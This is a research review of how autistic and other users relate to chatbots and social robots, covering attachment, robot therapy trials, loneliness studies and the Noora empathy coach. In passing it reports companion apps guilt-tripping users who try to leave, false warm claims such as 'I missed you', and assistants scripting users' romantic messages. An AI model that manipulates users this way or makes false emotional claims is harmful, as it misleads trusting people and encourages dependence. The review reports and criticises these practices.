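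An experiment that randomly assigns the assistant's wording could be more useful to a developer. Half of the new users in the study would get an assistant that says "I missed you", and the other half one that says "Welcome back". If attachment grew faster with the first version, and the difference was larger among autistic users, that would be good evidence for changing the character, even if the cause of the difference were unknown.

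### Six autistic adults and a chatbot called Kuki

In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2024), six autistic and six non-autistic adults chatted for one to four weeks with Kuki, a chatbot with the character of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds. They could talk about anything, and averaged about 13 minutes a day. The researchers then interviewed them and analysed more than 16,000 messages.

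The autistic participants were willing to talk to the chatbot Kuki but showed no sign of forming a relationship with it. They trusted Kuki more than the non-autistic participants did, hoped for empathy and wanted to talk in more depth. The non-autistic participants kept testing what the chatbot could do and were content with basic conversation.

Six people are too few to rule much out. Even if one in five autistic users would form a bond within a month, a random group of six would include none of them about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Kuki was also much worse at conversation than current assistants. Its developers built it over some 20 years in a markup language for scripting replies, whereas language models compose a new reply to each message. Participants who wanted depth and did not get it had little reason to become attached, and they might have responded differently to a model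 that provided it.

Their greater trust deserves as much attention as the lack of a relationship. A user can believe a chatbot's false promise, and be harmed by it, without feeling any bond with the chatbot. A sample of twelve people can only suggest that autistic users tend to trust chatbots more and test them less. If they do, the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about itself matters more for them than the surveys of attachment indicate.

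### Are these bonds attachment?

The surveys use "attachment" loosely. In psychology the term comes from the study of infants and the adults who care for them, and it has a narrower meaning. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that bonds with AI companions meet the narrower definition. Attachment relationships have four established markers:

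- Proximity maintenance: the person tries to stay close to the other, physically or psychologically.
- Separation distress: they are upset when the other is lost or unavailable.
- Safe haven: they turn to the other for comfort under stress.
- Secure base: the relationship makes them feel safe enough to get on with life and explore.

De Freitas finds evidence of all four. In a study of 14 Replika users, participants made the app part of their lunch breaks or bedtime routines. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Boles (2026) reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users also grieve when a companion's personality changes. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and very unlikely to reject anyone.

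*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more cautious assessment, a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also conclude that people's involvement varies widely.

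The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because behaviour that fits a marker often has other explanations. A chat at bedtime may be a habit, like reading a novel. People also get upset when a favourite programme ends or a bank redesigns its app. The secure base is the hardest marker to establish. Researchers would have to show that users go out and do more because they have the companion, which closeness ratings and daily routines can't do.

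Frequent use is poor evidence of attachment for similar reasons. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* reports a substantial link between how often Chinese users opened their companion apps and how attached they felt, and interprets it through attachment theory. But people use any product more when they like it, and companies can also raise use directly. According to the HBS AI Institute, an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. Someone who stays because the companion sounded hurt may be acting out of politeness or duty. A literal reader has even more reason to stay, because they may believe the companion really is hurt.

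The evidence on addiction has a similar weakness. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and described people addicted to role-play, companionship or asking endless questions. These accounts show that some users feel they have lost control, but they come only from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common addiction is. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* counts at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance abuse, and warns against calling heavy use an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control.

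*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* identifies a related fault in measures of dependence. Some may fail to distinguish emotional reliance from practical reliance, so a programmer who would struggle to meet a deadline without ChatGPT could score high. Others measure emotional bonds but not dependence, so someone who enjoys a nightly chat with a companion chatbot and also has a full social life could score high too.

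The reviewers' caution about the word "attachment" is justified on present evidence, but that doesn't make the bonds trivial. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* concludes that chatbots can respond in ways that create feelings of connection, and warns that participants who lose access to one after a study may be at risk of grief. Developers can take that risk seriously before psychologists agree on what to call the bond.

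Unlike the Replika users, users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to the HBS AI Institute. Some of that difference must come from who chooses to download a companion, but some may come from the character. Developers control the character, so this comparison may be more useful to them than the dispute over terms.

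## Do robots help autistic children in controlled trials?

Trials can show what happens to autistic people after they spend time with a talking machine, which surveys can't. In many of these trials, therapists teach social skills to autistic children using social robots, which are physical robots built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. The children usually learn about as much as they do from similar lessons with a person, and in several small trials they learned more. But the average gains are modest, few researchers have checked whether they last, and an adult was nearly always in the room.

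### What happens in a session

*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical setup from a trial in Romania with 61 children aged three to six. The child sits at a table facing NAO, a humanoid robot about the size of a two-year-old. One therapist sits at the side of the table, and another behind the child to supervise the robot. The robot might show the child how to play with a toy car and ask them to copy it. It waits for a response, then praises the child or asks them to try again. After three failed attempts, a therapist helps.

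The lessons also cover turn-taking and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as someone else, for instance by following their gaze. In the easiest joint attention exercise, the robot looks at a picture, points to it and says "look", while in the hardest it only looks. The lessons' format comes from applied behaviour analysis, a widely used and much-criticised therapy that rewards children for the behaviour the therapist wants.

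Some programmes are more playful. In the 10- to 20-minute sessions that *QAMQOR* describes, the robot leads dances, acts out fairy tales and asks children to touch parts of its body. A therapist is there to give extra guidance.

These robots are often less independent than they look. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier robot therapy relied on "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In the Romanian trial, the robot followed its script automatically, but the supervisor could correct it when it misjudged what the child had done. In *Smiles as a Signal of Prosocial Behaviors Toward the Robot*, an operator improvised the robot's movements whenever the therapist was not giving it cues. A child's progress in such a session therefore partly reflects the skill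 of the adult controlling or correcting the robot, whom the child may not have noticed.

### As good as ordinary therapy

In December 2025, the European project behind the Romanian sessions published two randomised trials. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 69 children, on average 4.4 years old, had 12 clinic sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional treatment. Outcomes were equivalent, but the children with the robot were more engaged. The second trial used a simpler, portable set-up suitable for schools or homes. Its 63 children, on average 5.9 years old, had five sessions, and outcomes with the robot were again equivalent to those with standard treatment.

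The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. A child may well smile at a robot because robots are fun, and interest in a robot is different from interest in people. In one home trial, the children who lost access to their robot improved more with other people than those who kept it.

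Neither of David's trials included a group of children who had no therapy, and the researchers said they would like to see one in future work. Without such a group, equivalence can't show that the robot was better than nothing. Suppose both groups gained five points on an imitation test. Four-year-olds develop quickly and children get used to being tested, so they might have gained the same five points without therapy. The robot and the therapist would then be equivalent because neither had any effect.

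Billing and colleagues say that applied behaviour analysis has the most consistent support of any autism therapy, but that it has to be intensive and extensive to work. Traditional programmes often take 20 to 40 hours a week, according to *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* (Benedicto-Rodríguez, Bellon-Berna and Ferrández, 2025). Five sessions is a tiny fraction of that, so we can learn little from the evidence for the full programme about whether five sessions of conventional therapy work, or whether matching them is an achievement.

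The equivalence result is still useful to a clinic already committed to offering these lessons. If a robot can take over some of the repetition without making outcomes worse, therapists may have more time for other work. The trials don't show that therapists can leave the robot unsupervised, because a therapist supervised it throughout.

### Trials in which the robot did better

In *Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children*, Chung, Sin and Chow (2025) randomly assigned 60 autistic children to lessons with a NAO robot assisting the therapist, the same lessons from a therapist alone, or no lessons. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports that the children were aged 5 to 11 and had an IQ of at least 70, and that the lessons were 12 weekly sessions of games, stories, songs and dances.

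The robot group improved more than both the therapist-taught and untreated groups on the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which an examiner watches how a child communicates and plays. Parents' answers to a questionnaire about their child's social behaviour favoured both taught groups over the untreated one, but did not differ significantly between robot and therapist. So the evidence that the lessons helped is stronger than the evidence that the robot made them more effective. But a trial with only 20 children in each group has a good chance of detecting only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the questionnaire may have missed a smaller advantage for the robot. Chung and colleagues did not test the children again later.

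*Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* (So, Law and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with a follow-up after one month. The 38 children were aged six to nine, attended a special school in Hong Kong and had an average IQ in the low forties. Over six half-hour sessions, they watched short plays in which one character fails to notice what the other is looking at. Two small robots performed the plays for half the children, and two researchers performed the same plays for the rest. An adult sat beside each child and asked them to point to what each character was looking at.

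Children who watched the robots initiated shared attention with others more often than before, both right after the sessions and a month later. They also followed other people's gaze and pointing more often, but this gain was statistically significant only at one month. Children who watched people showed no significant change in either skill.

However, the robots delivered the lessons more reliably than the people did. Two reviewers who watched the recordings judged that the robot sessions followed the planned procedure 97 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the human sessions. The children may have learned more because they were watching robots or because they saw the lesson as designed. If the second explanation is right, better-rehearsed actors might have taught them as well as the robots did.

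A team at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa tried to rule out explanations of this kind. In *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction*, 32 autistic children, on average seven and a half years old, practised theory of mind through role-plays with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each child received both robot training and standard therapy, in random order. In a control condition, a clinician imitated the robot's behaviour. Children improved significantly with the robot but not with standard therapy or the clinician.

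According to the trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* (2025), sessions lasted about 45 minutes, twice a week, and the experts who scored the children did not know which training each child had received. That guards against scorers favouring the robot. But the team registered the trial in 2025, more than a year after enrolling the last child, so its stated hypothesis that only the robot would bring improvement doesn't count as an advance prediction. The entry also lists a final enrolment of 46 children, 14 more than the published summary reports.

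The design is also a weakness, because every child tried both treatments. That suits drugs that leave the body between periods, but a child won't forget a social skill during a break of one or two weeks. Children who trained with the robot first may therefore have started standard therapy with less left to gain. The last test came at the end of the second period, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted.

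Other teams have tested adding robots to therapy. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) studied a more child-led form of behavioural therapy with 73 children. According to the review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, children who had this therapy with a robot improved more in social communication than those who had it without one or had standard care. *Sally and… Cozmo?* (Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues, 2025) reported larger gains in theory of mind when therapists used a cheap toy robot with 14 children than with standard therapy alone.

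The results are mixed. In an experiment by Srinivasan and co-workers with 36 children, described by So and colleagues, joint attention improved in the groups that had usual care or a human-led rhythm programme, but not in the robot group. The robot could not perform all the movements in the rhythm programme, so the comparison between the robot and human-led groups was uneven. A trial with toddlers found no significant benefit for joint attention, and the review *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* concludes from it that robots may not suit every young autistic child.

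### Pooled results

Small trials can easily mislead, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, found 40 studies, with an average of only about ten autistic participants each. In seven randomised trials that measured social functioning, children taught with robots did better than the control group by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a child picked at random from the robot group would outscore one from the control group about 60 percent of the time. The plausible range for the difference ran from 0.09 standard deviations, which parents would hardly notice, to 0.61.

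Kouroupa and colleagues included only two trials of emotional skills, and the average was too uncertain to be useful. Three trials of motor skills showed no benefit. Some of the randomised trials in their review compared the robot with a human therapist and others with a waiting list, so the average of 0.35 mixes two different comparisons.

In a more recent meta-analysis of 14 studies with 408 autistic children, Wang and colleagues estimated a much larger effect of 0.83 (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*). Robots may have improved, but the two analyses also counted different things. Wang and colleagues combined 58 results across several areas of development, and their estimates varied with the type of experiment and with whether a study had a control group. Kouroupa and colleagues included only randomised trials and kept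 social outcomes separate, so their lower figure is the safer guide to what a robot adds to a child's social skills.

Wang and colleagues also found that the effect shrank as teachers became less involved. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots*, found a similar pattern among learners in general. They collected 146 studies of robots that taught cognitive skills, 78 of which had control groups, and grouped the results by what the robot did and what it was compared with.

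| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kouroupa and colleagues | Robot against any control, social skills of autistic children | 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | Robot programmes, all skills of autistic children | 0.83 |
| De Winter and colleagues | Robot against no teaching | 0.75 |
| De Winter and colleagues | Robot alongside a human teacher, against a human teacher | 0.88 |
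| De Winter and colleagues | Robot instead of a human teacher, against a human teacher | -0.06 |
| De Winter and colleagues | Robot against a virtual interface | 0.20 |

A robot that replaced the teacher did about as well as the teacher, and robots of all kinds did much better than no teaching, so the figures don't establish that robots help only when a person is present. The gap between 0.88 and -0.06 also comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in subject, age group and quality. De Winter and colleagues also suspect reporting bias, because papers from outside Europe described robots in more positive language.

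None of these averages can estimate what a conversation does for someone who talks to an assistant for company. The comparison with no teaching might seem the closest, because someone using a chatbot alone at midnight would often have no conversation otherwise, but those studies tested whether people had learned a lesson.

### Are robots easier because they are predictable?

Researchers usually attribute the robots' appeal to their simplicity and predictability. Empathizing–systemizing theory, which So and colleagues draw on, holds that autistic people are more at ease with systems that follow rules than with people, who often don't. A robot can repeat a gesture identically, has a simple face and makes few social demands. On this account, the child is less anxious and can focus more on the lesson.

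Some experiments support the idea that predictable behaviour helps. Dubois-Sage and colleagues describe a study in which researchers programmed a robot never to behave the same way in two sessions, and autistic children's attention to the activity became less steady. In *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy*, children had up to ten 15-minute sessions with the NAO robot and were more engaged in familiar activities than in unfamiliar ones.

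The main rival explanation for the benefit is that robots are new and exciting, and most trials end before the excitement fades. In the studies covered by *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, robot programmes averaged nine sessions of 25 minutes, or less than four hours in total. The children's preference for familiar activities over new ones suggests that novelty isn't the whole explanation. But a child could enjoy a familiar song mainly because a robot is singing it, so novelty may still account for some of the benefit.

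The evidence that children learn from robots because robots look simple is weaker. Behaviorist Book Club's *Artificial scaffolding* summarises a 2023 experiment in which a humanoid robot raised autistic children's theory-of-mind scores more than a plain cube-shaped one. A robot may need a face and a body to act out social situations, even if its movements should stay easy to predict.

In the Genoa trial, children did not improve when the clinician imitated the robot, giving the same exercises in much the same style. Predictable exercises were therefore not enough. The clinician may have been less consistent than a machine, or children may respond to something else about robots, such as their faces, their novelty or the lack of social pressure. The trial can't separate these possibilities, and So and colleagues' actors show how hard it is for people to keep to a script.

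The experiment with the deliberately unpredictable robot is the most relevant of these to an assistant's character, because it varied the behaviour of a single robot. It gives some support to keeping an assistant's manner consistent. But steady attention to an activity is a narrow measure, and results from children with a robot may not apply to adults reading text.

### What the trials train children to do

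Some autistic scholars and disability researchers object to the goals of these trials. They argue that many of the programmes train children to appear non-autistic instead of helping them communicate in their own way. A child can learn to make eye contact on cue and still find it just as uncomfortable. Many autistic adults call hiding their autistic traits "masking" and describe it as exhausting.

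The plays used by So and colleagues illustrate the objection. One character, Skye, "behaved like an individual with autism". His friend Dash likes the look of the swings in the park, but Skye looks at the slide and suggests playing there. Dash corrects him: "Look at me! I am looking at the swing." In each play, the autistic character is the one who misunderstands and has to change. The double empathy view holds that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, and on that view Dash could equally have named the swing.

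The choice of measures raises the same problem. Chung and colleagues and the Romanian team both used ADOS scores to judge progress, but clinicians use the ADOS to diagnose autism. A better score means that an examiner saw fewer signs of autism. It doesn't show whether the child is communicating more easily or has learned to hide discomfort.

Researchers have several replies. So and colleagues point out that early difficulties with joint attention go together with language delays, so the skill matters for reasons other than looking typical. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that David and colleagues consulted parents, teachers and children when developing their trials. Benedicto-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge criticisms that traditional behavioural programmes are rigid, emotionally demanding and poor at helping children use their skills in daily life.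 They favour the child-led therapy used in the Dutch trial, pivotal response treatment, which starts from the child's own interests.

These replies work better for some goals than for others. A child who learns to ask for a toy gets the toy, so the child has an obvious reason to want the skill. The case for teaching joint attention depends on whether the training later improves language, and a correlation between the two doesn't show that it does. Eye contact is the hardest goal to defend, because the benefit may go mainly to the person being looked at. Consulting parents and children is worthwhile, but autistic adults who had similar therapy as children could say more about its later effects.

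Trials could also ask the children how they feel. Benedicto-Rodríguez and colleagues had children choose a face to show their mood before and after each session. Mood scores rose significantly among the nine who worked with a robot but not among the eight who worked with an instructor. The groups were tiny, and the researchers considered the children's preferences when forming them. Most of the randomised trials in Kouroupa and colleagues' review did not report whether any child was harmed or upset.

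The objection would be stronger against an assistant that corrected an adult's way of talking without being asked. Parents agree to therapy on a child's behalf, but an adult who opens ChatGPT to plan a meal hasn't agreed to any.

### From the clinic to a private chat

The trials differ from an adult's conversations with a language model in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Robot trials | An adult's private chats |
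|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly 3 to 12 | 18 and over |
| Body | A robot that moves, points and looks | Text on a screen, or a voice |
| Script | Short exercises with fixed steps | A newly composed reply each time, on almost any subject |
| Supervision | A therapist or researcher in the room | Usually nobody |
| Duration | A few hours over several weeks | Possibly hours a day, for years |

Age is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to adults. Kouroupa and colleagues found larger benefits in trials with younger children, and age accounted for almost a third of the variation between trials. This trend gives no reason to expect adults to benefit as much, but it comes from a dozen trials with children and can't predict results for adults. *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025), a Yale dissertation, presents what it calls the first robots developed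 specifically for autistic adults.

The lack of a body may matter less. De Winter and colleagues found that robots had only a small advantage over virtual interfaces, at 0.20 standard deviations. But that estimate comes from lessons in cognitive skills, and a chatbot can't practise joint attention the way a robot can, because it has no gaze to follow.

The script matters more for an assistant's character. A trial robot gives each instruction in the same words every time, and its designers have approved every sentence. A language model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, even if its tone hardly changes. It is patient like the robot but less predictable, so evidence about scripted robots can't simply be applied to it. Ramnauth's dissertation also describes the first use of foundation models, a broad class of AI that includes language models, to deliver unscripted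 therapy, so research on such systems has barely begun.

Scripts also limited what the robots could say about themselves and the child. In the Romanian trial, the robot said "well done" when a child did the exercise correctly and otherwise asked the child to try again, so its praise was literally true. The robot had no need to tell a child that it had missed them, and none of these researchers set out to test the effect of such a statement. The trials therefore provide no evidence on whether warm claims help or harm people who take them literally.

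Supervision and duration affect safety as well as benefit. In the toddler trial, three children became distressed at their first session and left the study. An adult was there to notice their distress, and the other children had only four ten-minute sessions. Someone who talks to an assistant alone every evening has to notice for themselves if the conversations are making them feel worse, and any harm has far longer to build up.

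## Does comfort with a machine carry over to people or replace them?

Feeling at ease with a machine could help someone deal with people or give them a reason to avoid people. Researchers call it transfer when a skill or habit practised with a machine carries over to people, and displacement when time with the machine replaces time with people. The few relevant trials have had mixed results. Autistic children who kept a robot at home grew calmer but seemed to lose interest in people, while autistic teenagers and adults who practised one conversational skill with a chatbot got better at using it with a person. Among chatbot users in general, the heaviest users tend to be worse off, but randomised trials haven't shown that the chatbot is the cause.

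### Taking the robot away

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China whose families already had a Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot that follows spoken commands, tells stories and runs quizzes. The children had been using it for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned half the families to carry on as usual and half to put the robot out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks.

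Guardians rated each child's anxiety, empathy and social motivation (the drive to seek out and enjoy company). The children answered questions about their own anxiety and took a test in which they named emotions from photographs of eyes. Higher scores are better for the first three measures below, and lower scores for the last two.

| Measure | Source of the score | Kept the robot | Lost the robot |
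|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.10 → 30.21 | 32.80 → 41.17 |
| Empathy | Guardian | 37.40 → 34.89 | 34.80 → 40.61 |
| Emotions named from eyes (out of 28) | Child's test | 13.80 → 13.26 | 13.75 → 16.61 |
| Anxiety | Guardian | 37.80 → 32.58 | 40.35 → 40.17 |
| Anxiety and depression | Child | 63.95 → 40.21 | 69.20 → 68.83 |

Social motivation fell by 4.9 points among children who kept the robot and rose by 8.4 among those who lost it. Guardians' anxiety ratings fell by 5.2 points in the first group and by only 0.2 in the second. The children's answers showed a much larger drop in anxiety with the robot, but Meng and colleagues give those answers less weight because the children were young. Most of the children needed someone to read the questions aloud.

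Guardians gave examples of these changes. One boy who had lost the robot began bringing his mother a picture book and asking her to read. A girl in the same group covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest. Among those who kept the robot, one boy took it into a corner when guests came, and another could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused when his little sister cried. Losing the robot doesn't seem to have upset the children for long. One guardian said the child asked where it was a few times and adapted after about a week.

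Meng and colleagues explain the loss of interest in people as a "comfort trap", in which the machine's predictability and constant availability calm the child but also reduce their need to practise with people, who expect something back. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not measure how well the children tolerated uncertainty or how they divided their time. One way to test it would be to check whether the children whose anxiety fell most also lost the most interest in people. If they were different children, comfort would be a poor explanation for the loss of interest.

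### How far to trust the result

The effect is suspiciously large. By the end of the trial, the two groups differed in social motivation by 1.75 standard deviations. That is five times the average benefit Kouroupa and colleagues found when robots taught autistic children social skills, and putting a desktop robot in a cupboard is unlikely to help a child that much more than a course of lessons.

Guardians' expectations could explain part of the result. They knew whether the robot was gone, and a parent who has just taken it away may be more likely to notice when the child brings a picture book. General optimism can't fully explain the result, though, because the same guardians reported almost no improvement in anxiety. They would have needed a more specific expectation, such as a belief that robots keep children away from people.

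The eyes test is harder to dismiss, since each photograph has a right answer and the guardians did not do the scoring. Both groups took it three times, so practice with the test can't explain why only one group improved. Guardians also listed naming feelings in pictures as a common use of the Qrobot, so the children who kept it had more chance to practise something like the test, yet they did slightly worse than before. But a child who can name emotions in photographs may still not know how to comfort a crying sister.

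A more serious problem is that families changed other things when they removed the robot. Of the 18 guardians in that group whose data the researchers could analyse, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine described more television or tablet use. The children may have become more sociable because their parents spent more time with them, not because the robot was gone. This matters to a designer because, if shared activities made the difference, families could add them and keep the robot, along with the relief from anxiety. A third group that kept the robot and also spent more time together would have separated the two explanations.

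The researchers had no usage logs, so they could not check whether the children who used the robot most changed most. By chance, the children who lost the robot also had a longer autism history, averaging 21 months compared with 15 for the others, and may have been more ready to turn to people. Adjusting for this difference hardly changed the results, but adjustment is unreliable in such a small sample.

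The fall among children who kept the robot is also puzzling, because nothing had changed for them. The robot may have been reducing their interest in people since it arrived, but the trial has no scores from before then and no comparison group that never had a robot. Their guardians may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and rated the children more harshly.

These findings are weak evidence of what would happen if an adult lost access to a chatbot. A five-year-old without a robot usually has a parent nearby, and in many of these families the parent stepped in. An adult who lives alone and stops using a chatbot may just have less conversation.

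### A chatbot that teaches one skill

Noora is a chatbot from Stanford University that teaches people how to reply when someone shares good or bad news. It presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful", and the user marks it as positive, neutral or negative and then types or speaks a reply. A language model, GPT-4 in the trial, grades the reply and explains the grade. Noora fills the screen with confetti if the reply is good and shows an example that the research team wrote if it is poor.

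*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 to use Noora or join a waiting list. The Noora group's target was ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Before and after this period, each participant had an informal video call of about 20 minutes with a specialist, who included remarks such as "I woke up with a really bad headache this morning". The share of these remarks that received a suitable reply rose from 17 to 51 percent in the Noora group and from 29 to 31 percent in the waiting-list group.

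Unlike most robot researchers, Koegel and colleagues tested the skill with a person and without the machine. In nearly all the final calls, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in. But the improvement was small. The specialist had to include at least five such remarks per call, and in a call with five, a rise of 34 percentage points means fewer than two extra suitable replies. Results also varied widely, as two participants described in the study went from 20 to 100 percent, while about a third of the group improved only a little.

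The trial has some weak points. A technical fault affected the first ten people in the Noora group, so the researchers replaced them, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. The Noora group also started 12 points lower and had more room to improve. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) gives the average gain as 38 percent, in line with a figure in the journal article, but the averages before and after differ by 34 points. No one retested the participants months later, and the remarks in the calls closely resembled the ones they had practised.

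*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study, in which three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts. Job coaches then brought up a mistake at work or a stressful day in ordinary conversation. One intern's share of suitable replies rose from about half to between 75 and 100 percent. All three improved soon after they started using Noora, and they started at different times, so a shared event at the hospital is an unlikely cause.

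Participants in the first trial recognised whether a statement was positive, neutral or negative about 93 percent of the time. They mostly knew how the speaker felt but lacked the reply that other people expect. *Noora*, on the blog Autism Answers Back, objects that such a programme trains only one side of the conversation. It points out that the researchers did not measure whether conversations felt better to the autistic participants, whether their partners understood them more, or whether anyone became less lonely. It suggests a version that would use model answers by autistic writers and also teach non-autistic people to recognise autistic empathy.

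Some of Noora's corrections support this objection. When one participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too", Noora marked it wrong for turning attention to the participant, but two human graders thought the reply was fine. The graders agreed with Noora's grades 85 percent of the time overall, so a user who takes each correction as a rule would learn some rules that people don't follow.

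Koegel and colleagues respond that many autistic people prefer accommodation but others want help, and that 51 of the 53 people they spoke to said they wanted to improve their socialising. That answers the charge that they imposed the training. But people can want to fit in because others treat them badly when they don't. The trial also can't show whether Noora's users formed better friendships or only got higher scores.

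The researchers designed Noora not to become a companion. Users can't choose the topic or continue the conversation, partly because earlier research suggested that autistic adults may be very trusting of chatbots. When Noora says it is stressed about work, the statement is false in the same way as "I missed you", since Noora has no job, but the exercise format makes it much clearer that the statement is made up.

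Chatbots with a defined task have had good results in ADHD too. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* describes a trial in which children with ADHD who read interactively with a chatbot became more cooperative with their parents, and the chatbot worked as well as professional social workers. In another trial, a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy helped adults with ADHD regulate their emotions. Better regulation is a benefit in itself, but it doesn't show that they got on better with other people.

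The Qrobot and Noora trials can't establish that machines help when built to teach and do harm when built for company, because the trials also differed in the participants' ages, the comparison group and the outcomes.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with 981 people over four weeks. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

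None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had, but this is only a correlation. A break-up, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all changes how lonely people are.

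In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' relationships or social health. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the chatbot group's three and a half hours of conversation is far less than a devoted user may have in a weekend. People who most wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism would predict.

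Asking people to use an assistant for emotional support may have a clearer effect on how they feel about the assistant. In the exploratory *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or a similar tool this way, while 60 others carried on as usual. Over five weeks, the first group reported growing attachment to AI. This doesn't show that AI replaced people in their lives, because someone can grow fonder of an assistant and still see friends as often as before.

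Surveys of people who already use AI companions have more negative findings, but they can't establish causation. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, 237 of whom also shared their conversations. People who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they told the chatbot a lot about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since unhappy people have more reason to look for companionship and more troubles to confide.

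The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the lower well-being among people who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from an AI companion. The same doubt about cause and effect applies to that pattern.

Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who confided more in a chatbot spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had slightly lower well-being. The estimated effect of confiding on well-being through time in person was only -0.02, compared with a coefficient of 0.74 for well-being at the first survey. The study measured both confiding and time in person at the second survey, so a shrinking social life could have led people to confide in the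 chatbot, rather than the other way around.

Averages may also hide opposite effects. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, of whom 12 percent had first come for companionship and 31 percent out of curiosity about the technology. They sorted users into seven types, some of whom gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. Usage did not directly predict loneliness, and personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were more informative. Counting hours would therefore be a poor way for a developer to find the users who need help.

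An assistant can also come between people without taking up much of their time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could leave users with distorted beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

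Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, emojis included, and tell them how many hours to wait. They came back each time for the next line. Some later regretted sending the messages, saying "it wasn't me". Users rated these kinds of risky conversations more favorably than average, so training an assistant on user approval alone could make the problem worse.

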